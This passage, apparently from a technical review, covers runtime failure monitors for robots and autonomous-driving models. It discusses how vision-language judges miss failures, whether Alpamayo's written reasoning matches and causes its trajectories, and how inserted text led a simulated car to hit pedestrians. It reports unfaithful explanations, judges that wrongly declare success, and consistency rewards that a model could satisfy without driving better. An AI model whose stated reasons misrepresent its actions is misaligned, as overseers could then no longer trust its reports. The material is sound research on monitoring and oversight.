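*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a system that monitors robots while they work. It runs two checks side by side, one for erratic motion and one for steady motion that doesn't accomplish the task.

The first check is purely statistical. The robot plans a sequence of h actions, carries out the first k, and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap for h − k steps. Because its network generates plans partly at random, the check draws many samples of each plan and measures the distance D between the two distributions over the overlap. It adds up these distances as the robot works:

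η = D(plan 1, plan 2) + D(plan 2, plan 3) + …

The detector raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful runs stay below. η grows quickly if the robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but it stays low if the robot smoothly puts an object in the wrong place.

The second check covers the calm failures. GPT-4o receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons about the robot's progress and answers "ok" or "failure". This took 14 seconds on average, which the researchers considered acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs immediate help. (A later section discusses pairing fast and slow monitors.)

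| Test | Result | Motion check | GPT-4o | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated, erratic failures | failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| | successes without an alarm | 94% | 91% | 87% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | failures caught | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| | successes without an alarm | 90% | 100% | 90% |

In simulated tests with mostly calm failures, the motion check caught only 44% of failures, while the two checks together caught 93%. Combining them can add false alarms, since either check can raise one. In the box test, the combination was less accurate overall than the motion check alone (91% against 96%). The chair test had only 20 runs.

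The motion check does poorly on π0, a newer robot model. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 0.578, where guessing would score 0.5.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, probably the strongest recent successor that still gives reasons. A conventional detector first compares the camera image with recorded demonstrations and marks the regions that differ. If enough of the image differs, a vision-language model receives the current image, the matching demonstration image, the marked regions and a description of the task. It then decides whether the difference is harmless, like a person walking past in the background, or a failure, like a spilled cup.

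Rolland and colleagues report a 17.38% gain in failure-detection accuracy over existing methods on their own collection of household and industrial tasks. In one soldering episode they show in detail, the language model removed false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. The reasoning never runs if a failure looks like a normal demonstration, a weakness the design shares with Kimbrell and colleagues' uncertainty-triggered logic.

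Some newer monitors don't use language. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes one that reads the robot model's internal signals and runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than an external foundation-model monitor.

### Invented objects and missing facts

Many of the wrong verdicts come from a bad description of the scene. In the driving tests, the object detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard when there was no billboard. Given that description, the language model reasonably raised an alarm, but the alarm was false, and a car that acted on the reason the model gave would drive through the stop sign.

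A description can also be accurate but ambiguous. The detector described a house next to the sidewalk as a "house on the sidewalk", and the language model treated the house as an obstruction.

Some errors arose in the language model's reasoning. The model once flagged "a building by the road" because it might block the view, although it accepted similar buildings in other scenes. It also judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal, reasoning that the vehicle should recognize and obey stop signs. Elhafsi and colleagues found that listing the objects in a different order reversed both verdicts. The order of a list doesn't affect whether a building blocks the view, so the stated reasons can't fully account for the verdicts. A monitor's explanation may therefore not reflect how the monitor reached its own decision, in addition to leaving the robot's decision unexplained.

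Missing facts also led to worse explanations in *REFLECT*. In one episode, a robot failed to pick up an egg because the fridge was closed. When GPT-4 wrote its own summary of the sensor records, it left out the fridge door, and its explanation covered only the empty gripper. The full method produced good explanations for 11 of the 16 real execution failures, compared with 6 when GPT-4 wrote the summaries, 8 when sound was left out, and 1 when the captions came from a general image-captioning model. A caption like "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen" omits almost all the important details.

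Giving the images directly to a vision-language model removes the need for a written description but doesn't solve the problem. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models to judge whether a robot had completed its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether two parts touch, no model scored above 0.60. Newer models may do better.

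Training models specifically to detect robot failures didn't help either. All five models trained this way scored below the general models they were developed from. One had a published accuracy of 80.6%, on data in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, it classified 58 of the 60 attempts as failures.

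They also read some of the reasoning written by Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the test. In one of the *REFLECT* episodes, the robot drops an apple before reaching the bowl. In a step meant to verify the result, the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl, and it answered "success". In another case, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, while two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model received all three views but relied on the first and again answered "success".

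In the inspected errors, the model tended to assume success unless it found proof of failure. This default, the opposite of the one in Gilpin's monitor, leads to missed failures rather than false alarms. Longer reasoning did not prevent errors, as the model's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

Cropping the images to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. On the assembly tasks, it rose from 0.567 to only 0.591.

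## Comparing a driving model's stated reasoning with its trajectory

The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues built has to work out which action a scene requires. A driving VLA that writes its reasoning already names an action and gives a reason for it, so a monitor can check the planned trajectory against that text. Software engineers normally write a specification, a statement of what a program should do, before they test the program. Yu and colleagues asked whether the text that NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes for each plan can serve as a specification for that plan.

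Comparing a driving model's stated reasoning with its trajectory can help detect anomalous decisions only if the text is reliable and a program can do the comparison. The comparison is hard because the text is about lanes and other cars, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates.

By default, the model takes in 0.4 seconds of images from four cameras, along with 16 recent positions of the car, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). It outputs a trajectory of 64 points, one for each tenth of a second. A typical text output is "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red."

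### When the text is fit to check against

Yu and colleagues ran the model in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, on 3D scenes that NVIDIA's software had reconstructed from real drives. They collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory, called DriveAlignBench, chosen to cover many kinds of road and decision. Two of the researchers then judged whether each text was grounded, safe and coherent, based on the camera images and the video up to the moment of planning. They did this without using the trajectory, so a sensible plan couldn't improve the rating of a bad text.

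To meet the grounding condition, the model's images had to support every claim that the text used as a reason. "The car ahead is slower" failed if the images didn't show the relative speed, even if the claim was true. "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" failed the safety condition because a car was coming the other way. A text that proposed yielding to a merging vehicle by moving into that vehicle's lane would fail the coherence condition.

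Of the 150 texts, 100 met all three conditions. The other 50 included 43 with a grounding fault, 7 that proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 that were incoherent (six texts failed two conditions). One ungrounded text advised keeping distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" when the vehicle was in the next lane. Counting invented objects would miss this mistake because the vehicle was real. *VLADriveBench* counted invented objects in the CARLA simulator and found them in 3–21% of the Alpamayo models' texts in scenes with pedestrians.

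The trajectory can also share a grounding fault with the text, and a consistency check would then find nothing wrong. On an empty suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text cited obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. (CARLA's images look different from the model's training data, which probably made these inventions more common.)

Reliability also depended on the decision that the text described:

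| Decision in the text | Reliable texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Looking for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Changing lane | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

One text can appear in two rows, because it may contain one decision about speed and another about steering.

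An explanation for following a vehicle depends mostly on one claim, that there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A lane change needs more support, such as slower traffic ahead, a lane to move into and a clear gap in that lane. If each claim were true 80% of the time, independently of the others, an explanation with one claim would be grounded 80% of the time, and one with three claims only 51% of the time. Explanations for lane changes may therefore be wrong more often just because they make more claims, even if the model isn't much worse at detecting gaps than cars.

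The short video history could also contribute. In 0.4 seconds, a car travelling 10 km/h slower than yours gets only about 1.1 metres closer, which is hard to see at a distance. Yet *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier model in the family, describes how annotators used two seconds of video to identify the causes in that model's training examples. If the newer model was trained on similar examples, it may have learned to make claims about relative speed that its shorter video can't support.

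The model's stated reasoning is least usable as a specification for decisions such as overtaking and changing lanes, where a check would be especially useful. When the researchers tested their monitors, only 16 lane-change texts were reliable enough to use.

### Matching phrases to labels

Yu and colleagues count a trajectory as inconsistent if it contradicts the stated manoeuvre, omits it or differs from it materially. For example, a trajectory that only slows down is inconsistent with a text that calls for a complete stop. They built three monitors to detect such inconsistencies.

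The first monitor translates both the text and the trajectory into labels from the same fixed list. The labels come from *Alpamayo-R1* and describe simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate", "stop", "steer left" and "go straight". A dictionary of 200 phrases converts the text into labels, and a program labels each segment of the trajectory from its speed, acceleration and curvature. The monitor accepts the pair only if every manoeuvre in the text appears among the trajectory's labels, in the same order.

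NVIDIA used this kind of check in training. The model earned a reward of 1 if its text and trajectory matched in both speed and steering, and 0 if they didn't or if the program couldn't interpret the text. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that training with this and other rewards improved consistency by 37%. Yu and colleagues had to reconstruct the check from the published description, so their version may differ from NVIDIA's.

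A dictionary can't include every phrase, and "position for the upcoming turn" may mean the same as "move over". The labels also leave out the road, so when a car steers left to follow a bend, its trajectory could match a text about a left lane change that never happens. Training may have further weakened the check as a monitor. If a model has learned to satisfy a rule, its remaining inconsistencies will tend to be ones the rule can't detect.

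*DriveMA* (2026) avoids the dictionary by having the model output a label before the trajectory. Alpamayo 2 Super, the successor to Alpamayo 1.5, can also output such labels alongside its reasoning, according to NVIDIA. With a label, a monitor doesn't have to interpret free text, but it still needs the road's shape to tell a lane change from a bend. The label also contains no reasons, so a monitor can't test whether the scene justifies it. This kind of training encourages the trajectory to match the label but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed constraints have come mainly from rule-based software outside the VLA.

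### Giving the waypoints to a judge

The second monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, which is usually a large language model. The judge receives the text and a shortened trajectory that gives the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds. The prompt also contains a scoring guide, worked examples, and totals such as path length and final sideways displacement. The judge scores the pair from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement), and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

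A judge can recognize that "move over" and "merge right" describe similar manoeuvres, but it still doesn't know where the road is, because all the positions are relative to the car's initial heading. "Left" and "right" in the data mean left and right of a straight line drawn forward from the bonnet at the moment of planning.

This is misleading on a bend. A car at 36 km/h covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If it stays in the centre of a lane that curves right with a radius of 300 metres, it ends up about 64² / (2 × 300) = 6.8 metres to the right of the straight line along its initial heading. That is nearly two lane widths on a gentle curve, and a judge with only these numbers might well conclude that the car had changed lanes.

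### Measuring from the centre of the lane

The third monitor gives the judge the same data plus the car's position relative to its lane. This requires a high-definition map, a detailed digital map that includes the centre line of each lane. Many self-driving cars already carry one.

The program first has to find out which lane the trajectory follows. It lists the routes that the car could take from its current position along connected lanes, then chooses

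route = arg min_j Σ_k (e_{k,j})²

Here e_{k,j} is the distance of trajectory point k from the centre of candidate route j, with opposite signs for left and right. The points run from k = 0, the car's current position, to k = 64. The program sums the squared distances for each candidate and selects the one with the smallest total. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so a route that leads away from the trajectory soon has too large a total to be selected.

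In one test case, the model's stated reasoning was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane," and the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. When the judge (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) was given the trajectory only as raw waypoints, it flagged the pair as inconsistent because the car appeared to move right instead of left.

But the lane bends to the right. The car started 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre and finished 0.54 metres left of it, so it moved 1.5 metres to the left within the lane. If it had kept its original position in the lane, it would have finished roughly 8 metres to the right of its initial heading. When given the lane data, the same judge correctly accepted the pair.

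The route formula would easily have picked the correct lane here, even if another lane had continued straight ahead. The last trajectory point would have been about 7.5 metres from the straight lane's centre, adding about 57 to that lane's total, while its distance from the bending lane adds only 0.3.

The formula selects the route that best fits the trajectory, which isn't necessarily the route the car should take. If the text describes a need to turn right but the trajectory goes straight, the formula selects the straight route, and the trajectory's distances from that route's centre will be small. To catch this mismatch, the judge has to use the other lane data it receives, which include how much the trajectory and the selected route each change direction.

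### How many inconsistencies the monitors caught

Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable texts, 26 of which humans had labelled inconsistent. They tried four judges: Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open model; Opus 5.5; and Jev 1.14, a commercial model that outputs a probability for each possible score but no explanation.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high.

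| Monitor | Judge | Inconsistencies caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | none | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Raw waypoints | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Waypoints and lane data | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
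| | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

The best monitor, Opus 5.5 with lane data, raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct and 4 were false. It missed 5 inconsistencies and correctly raised no alarm on 70 pairs. Its precision was 84% and its recall 81%.

Label matching's F1 of 0.38 is slightly lower than the 0.41 a program would get by flagging every pair. That program would be useless, since it would catch all 26 inconsistencies but also raise 74 false alarms. An F1 of this size therefore means little when a quarter of the cases are inconsistent.

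Lane data helped every judge, mostly by reducing false alarms. It corrected false alarms on 21 different pairs, and in 16 of those the sideways movement relative to the lane differed by at least a metre from the sideways movement relative to the initial heading. This fits the explanation that bends caused most of the false alarms. With lane data, each judge also caught one to three more inconsistencies, in trajectories that had seemed to match the text only because of a bend.

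With lane data, the small Qwen model outperformed Opus 5.5 without it (0.71 against 0.61). For this task, the right measurements helped more than a stronger model. But the researchers also adapted the scoring guide and examples to the lane data, so the improvement comes from both changes.

The test included only 26 inconsistencies, of which 21 were caught, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 62% to 91%. The table shows only one of three runs for each judge, the one with the median F1. All but one of the timed judges were far too slow to check every plan as the car drives.

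### Judges that take words literally

Some of the remaining errors came from overly strict judgments of the text. For example, when a text called for a stop, Qwen3.5-4B rejected it because the car was still moving at 2 to 6 centimetres per second, which anyone in the car would have considered stopped.

The judge also rejected a "nudge" because the car moved about 3 metres sideways, from 1.8 metres right of the lane's centre to 1.4 metres left. The human annotators accepted it because the car didn't change lanes. But the judge's objection was reasonable. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, an ordinary car centred 1.4 metres to the left has its left wheels over the line. NVIDIA's list of driving decisions separates a nudge within the lane from one that crosses the line, but "nudge" alone doesn't specify which, so the score in cases like this depends on what people count as a nudge.

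Other errors happened because the judge had no data on other road users. One text was "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is moving slowly ahead." In the trajectory, the car sped up from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second, and Qwen concluded that it was closing the gap. The annotators judged the pair consistent and safe. Whether the gap shrinks also depends on the lead vehicle's motion, so the judge would need the distance to that vehicle at each moment, much as it needed the lane's centre to check a nudge. It would also need data on other road users to check "yield" and "merge behind".

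### Why other counts of agreement differ

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found much less agreement. In scenes where a model's text called for a move left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on. Alpamayo 1.5 ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), about what chance would give. AutoVLA, another driving model, did so in 66 of 74 scenes (89%) on recordings from the same collection.

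Their check uses the trajectory's endpoint without lane geometry, so it would count the nudge around the rubbish bin as a contradiction. The check may suit AutoVLA better. In another set of recordings, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories typically ended 7 metres apart, which looks more like turning than nudging, and a bend in the road is less likely to hide a turn than a nudge.

Bends in the road probably don't explain the whole result. If they were unrelated to the stated direction, they would shift the "left" and "right" groups by similar amounts. Lasting nudges of a metre each way would then still leave the groups' typical endpoints about 2 metres apart, but Alpamayo 1.5's were only 1 centimetre apart. The car may have already returned to its line by the last point, since NVIDIA defines a nudge within the lane as temporary, or many of the stated moves may never have happened. Repeating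 the count with distances from the lane's centre at every point would help show which. Manalu and colleagues also didn't exclude unreliable texts, whereas the 74% agreement in DriveAlignBench applies only to reliable ones and covers all kinds of decisions.

*VLADriveBench* found a similar problem with speed. It classified both the intention stated in the model's text and the car's motion as accelerating, maintaining speed or decelerating, then checked whether they matched. As Alpamayo 1.5 approached a stopped car blocking its lane, they matched 96% of the time at more than 20 metres but only 13% of the time between 10 and 20 metres. The model had braked early and was already crawling, but its text still described slowing down. A monitor that compared the two labels would raise an alarm, even though the car had nearly stopped and was in little danger of hitting the obstacle.

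### Reliability still needs a human

Humans wrote all the labels in DriveAlignBench, and one annotator wrote most of them. After a practice set of 20 pairs, the second annotator independently labelled only 10. The two agreed on reliability for 9 of these and on consistency for all 10. Two annotators who agree 75% of the time would still match on all 10 pairs about once in 18 attempts, so this check can't rule out a fair amount of disagreement.

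They did disagree more on a separate set of hazardous scenes, where the second annotator confirmed 13 of 19 reliability labels and 14 of 18 consistency labels. Deciding whether a text is a sound guide seems to be harder in dangerous situations, where the answer has the most consequences. (A later section covers how well the monitors detected unsafe trajectories.)

The study also covers only one model in one simulator. The much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026 according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, may produce texts that fail in different ways. Because the scenes were deliberately varied, they don't show how common unreliable texts and inconsistent plans are in ordinary traffic. If inconsistent plans are rarer there, the monitors' precision would be lower.

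The most serious limit for road use is that people removed the 50 unreliable texts before the test. Nobody can do this in a moving car, and Yu and colleagues leave automatic screening to future work. The critic that NVIDIA used to grade reasoning in training wouldn't be enough, because it compared each text with a reference answer, and no reference exists for a scene the car has just encountered. Another vision-language model could check the claims against the images, but it might confirm things that aren't there, like the model in Navasardyan and colleagues' tests that reported a dropped apple as being in the bowl.

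Screening out unreliable texts would also leave the accompanying plans unchecked for consistency, even though the car still drives on them. The 150 pairs included 17 unsafe trajectories, and 8 of these came with unreliable texts, so the consistency results cover only the other 9.

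## Whether the stated reasons drive the action

A text can pass every check and match the trajectory even if the model planned that trajectory for another reason. The text is then consistent with the action but not faithful to its cause. A text can also state the actual cause and still be inconsistent with the action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its text is "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing." There are four possibilities:

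| | Faithful: the pedestrian affects the plan | Unfaithful: the plan has another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The car stops. On an empty crossing it would have driven on. | The car stops because of a queue beyond the crossing, and would have stopped there anyway. |
| Inconsistent | The car slows to 20 km/h but doesn't stop. On an empty crossing it would have stayed at 50. | The car continues at 50 km/h, with or without a pedestrian. |

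In the lower left cell, the text gives a real reason but exaggerates the response.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues drew an early version of this distinction for driving in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). In their terms, an introspective explanation draws on the workings of the driving network, while a rationalization draws only on its output. To produce introspective explanations, they trained the explanation network to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network. But attention is weak evidence of a cause, because a network can attend to something that doesn't affect its output. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) count attention visualization among the methods that approximate a model's reasoning rather than expose it.

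### What each test can establish

In a text edit, researchers replace the model's text and keep everything else fixed, so the new text must have caused any change in the trajectory. But a network may react to the wording rather than the meaning, so a good test also includes a control, such as a paraphrase or the same words in random order.

In an object-removal test, researchers erase the pedestrian from the images and run the model again. If the car no longer stops, the pedestrian was a cause of the stop. This doesn't show that the model's written explanation was a cause, because the images usually also reach the planning part of the model directly. The explanation might be like a passenger's commentary, which can give the right reason for braking without influencing the driver. So an explanation can be faithful even if editing it doesn't change what the car does.

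In a sensor disturbance test, researchers add noise, blur or fog and check whether the text and the trajectory change together. The disturbance may cause both changes, so the test shows only a correlation between them. Consistency monitors compare an unedited text with its plan, and that comparison supports no causal claim.

### Editing what the model wrote

ORION is a driving VLA that describes the scene, lists the important objects and states a driving decision before it plans. Its developers wrote in *ORION* (2025) that the trajectory follows the reasoning. *VLADriveBench* first found that ORION's text and motion agreed, more closely than those of two Alpamayo models, and then replaced the text.

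ORION's text clearly affects its plan, but not through the meaning of the words. On an empty street in the CARLA simulator, ORION normally averaged 6.5 metres per second. When the researchers replaced its text with one that described a red light and called for a stop, it averaged 8.2. A text that ORION had once written before braking slowed it down, shortening the planned path by 0.44 metres over three seconds, but the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43. The researchers also replaced each text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that appeared in all of ORION's texts on that route. Three repetitions lengthened the path by 0.2 metres, and 150 shortened it by 3.7.

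Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. A text about a stationary car that wasn't there shortened its path by 0.39 metres over two seconds, and a text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the stationary-car text as the model drove, the car had covered 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. On the suburban route where invented obstacles had kept the car from finishing, it finished every time when they inserted a text about a clear road.

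The same influence can be dangerous. When the researchers put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted the clear-road text, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it had stopped every time.

Manalu and colleagues edited the texts of four models on recordings of real drives. They deleted the text, had a language model rewrite its decision (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", for example), negated the decision with a fixed template, or inserted a decision from another scene. From each change in the trajectory they subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase produced. For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement as a share of that:

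| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

Removing AutoVLA's text affected its actions the most, while text that called for a different action affected them much less. Rewriting the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Only Alpamayo 1.5's actions changed with all three changes of content, and they hardly changed when its text was removed.

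Written reasoning can also improve driving without accurately explaining it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1's average trajectory error was 2.06 metres with its written reasoning and 2.33 metres without it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it helps performance, and treat this as a separate property from faithfulness. The distinction is needed because even a string of meaningless words can change ORION's plan.

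### Removing objects and disturbing the cameras

In the object-removal test, Manalu and colleagues erased from every camera image the object named as the reason in each model's text, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's texts and for similar sets from Alpamayo R1 and AutoVLA. In every case the new text no longer mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence that the texts depend on what the cameras show.

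The trajectory didn't always change when the explanation did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers don't count how often this happened. Removing an object that the text didn't mention would also help show whether the named objects mattered more than others.

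*CausalDriveBench* described such changes in words instead of editing the images. It asked models what would happen if, say, a green light turned red, and had them plan a trajectory for the changed scene. Across models, answering correctly was not associated with planning correctly. The trajectories tended either to change too much or to stay as they were in the original scene.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested sensor disturbances on a much larger scale. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, and images too dark or too bright. They counted any change in wording as a changed explanation. The trajectory deviated from the clean one by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much, when it changed.

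The formula for these distances adds up squared differences over the whole trajectory. With 64 points, 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre.

The difference appeared within each of the eight conditions, from 13.5 times under light fog to 2.7 times under the heaviest noise, so it is not only the result of heavy disturbances changing everything. But Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational, since text and trajectory may both depend on the same damaged visual features.

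Part of the effect could even come from how the model draws random numbers. It uses them to choose words and to generate the noise from which the trajectory starts. The researchers reset the seed before each run, but if both steps draw on one sequence, a text of a different length changes the starting noise. The path would then change even if the model ignored the text. Resetting the seed again just before the trajectory step would rule this out.

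Such random variation isn't negligible. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) drew pairs of trajectories from the same model for the same disturbed images and measured an average spread of about a metre. For their test, they blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. In 265 valid runs, the text and the trajectory both changed in 83.4%, which they call "faithful", and only the trajectory changed in 14.3%, which they call a silent failure.

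Calling a case "faithful" because the text and the plan both changed claims too much. In an earlier part of the study, changing only the random seed altered the text in 88 of 100 scenes, so the disturbance may not have caused the new text. The silent failures are more useful evidence, because an unchanged text can't explain a changed plan. The other study's published precision and recall imply a similar rate, with the trajectory deviating by more than 5 metres while the text stayed identical in about 15% of all cases. The two studies used different disturbances and measures of change, so the close match may be a coincidence.

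### Why the studies disagree

*VLADriveBench* describes the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text as strong, while Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling between reasoning and action as weak. But both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its text, that Alpamayo R1 did so less reliably, and that ORION didn't respond to its text in any sensible way.

Most of the disagreement about Alpamayo 1.5 comes from measuring the effect against different baselines. *VLADriveBench* compared it with the usual variation between planning steps and found that the stationary-car text moved the plan by about one standard deviation. Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of blinding the car, which would make almost any other effect look small.

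In metres, the results are fairly close. Shortening the path by 0.39 metres in two seconds takes extra braking of about 0.2 metres per second squared, which would shorten a 6.4-second plan by 4 metres. Manalu and colleagues' rewritten decisions moved the end of the plan by 2.1 metres. The edits differed, so this comparison is rough. But *VLADriveBench* would predict a larger effect in CARLA, because the unfamiliar images probably make Alpamayo rely more on text. It therefore treats the sizes of its Alpamayo effects as upper limits.

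Comparing driving models trained with and without written reasoning tests whether learning to write reasons improves a model's driving. Manalu and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison of this kind by Song and colleagues, who found that planning stayed good without the reasoning and concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning. However, a model that has learned to write reasons might still rely on them.

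Measures of agreement differ even for the same model. Mayumu and colleagues report that when Alpamayo R1's text called for a nudge, the trajectory matched 100% of the time. Manalu and colleagues found that the same model's trajectory ended on the stated side in only 59 of 121 scenes. Both used NVIDIA's recordings, so the gap probably comes from how each group defined a match. (An endpoint measured without the shape of the road can mislead, as the trash bin example showed.)

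Mayumu and colleagues' results for stopping have a similar problem. They found that 37.9% of the texts that called for a stop came with a trajectory that didn't stop, meaning its final speed was at least 0.5 m/s. But a car that brakes steadily from 50 km/h to stop at a line 60 metres ahead needs 8.6 seconds. It would still be moving when the 6.4-second plan ended, so the rule would count a proper stop as a mismatch.

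The headline "fidelity" figure of 42.5% averages two scores, one for whether the text named the relevant objects and one for whether the motion matched the text. Neither score measures whether the stated reasons caused the motion. The 94 "missed pedestrians" are cases where the text didn't mention someone within a set distance of the car. Alpamayo writes only one short sentence, so it may have left out a person on the pavement because that person wasn't relevant to the driving decision.

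### What a mismatch can still reveal

Checking the car's actions against the text can be useful even if the text doesn't determine those actions, because the text is a second output based on the same images. If the text calls for a stop and the plan is to continue, usually at least one of them is wrong, regardless of what caused each.

Some independence between a model's explanations and its plans helps a monitor catch errors. If the explanations are wrong one time in ten and the plans always follow them, every wrong explanation produces a wrong plan that matches it, so a consistency monitor never raises an alarm. If explanations and plans are instead each wrong one time in ten, independently, at least 90% of the wrong plans would clash with a correct explanation. However, about half of the alarms would involve a wrong explanation and a good plan.

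Real models fall in between, because the text and the driving plan use the same visual features. Alpamayo 1.5's invented speed bumps are close to the first case, because the text was wrong but kept the car's speed down, so the text and the driving matched. *VLADriveBench* describes this as a tradeoff, because when the plan depends on the text, the text explains the plan better, but its errors can also affect the steering and brakes.

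If a system's stated reasoning can be unfaithful, a match between that reasoning and the system's action doesn't establish why it acted. When the text is "stop for the pedestrian" and the car stops, an investigator can't conclude that the pedestrian was the cause, because something the text never mentions may have shaped the behaviour, even if the reasoning looks sound. An engineer who sees a matching text might also look for a fault in the wrong place.

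### Training text and plan to agree

Alpamayo's developers rewarded the model when its text and trajectory matched. The model can earn this reward either by learning to carry out what it writes or by learning to describe more accurately what it was going to do anyway. In the second case, a consistency monitor would raise fewer alarms even though the car drives no better.

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether driving and reasoning improve together. They compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards. The trajectories often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

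They then trained a planner of their own to agree with itself at every step. Its text has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision (z₃). With o for the images and a for the trajectory, a text passes if

R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a) = 1

where R is 1 if the two items fit together and 0 if they don't. One misfit makes the whole product 0. The last term compares the trajectory directly with the justification, so a plan can't pass just by carrying out a decision that the reasons don't support.

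Foutter and colleagues present this as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient because a model can pass and still compute its trajectory without using the text. Whether it is necessary depends on the definition of faithfulness. For example, Alpamayo's imaginary speed bump fails the first term because nothing in the images supports it, but the text did hold the car back.

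To score the five terms, they trained a small vision-language model, which they named Pinocchio, on verdicts from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The planner then earned rewards for accurate trajectories and for Pinocchio's approval. They compared it with versions of the same planner that had other rewards, on about 20,000 German scenes that none had trained on:

| Reward in training | Average trajectory error | Texts that pass all five checks |
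|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 m | 28% |
| Accurate trajectory only | 4.17 m | 43% |
| Reasoning like an expert's, scored by a judge | 4.28 m | 58% |
| Accurate trajectory and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61% |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points, while the trajectories became about 4% less accurate. So on ordinary driving, the training improved the agreement without improving the decisions. Gemini also did the final grading, after supplying the verdicts that Pinocchio learned from, so the planner may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. (Gemini had agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the check.)

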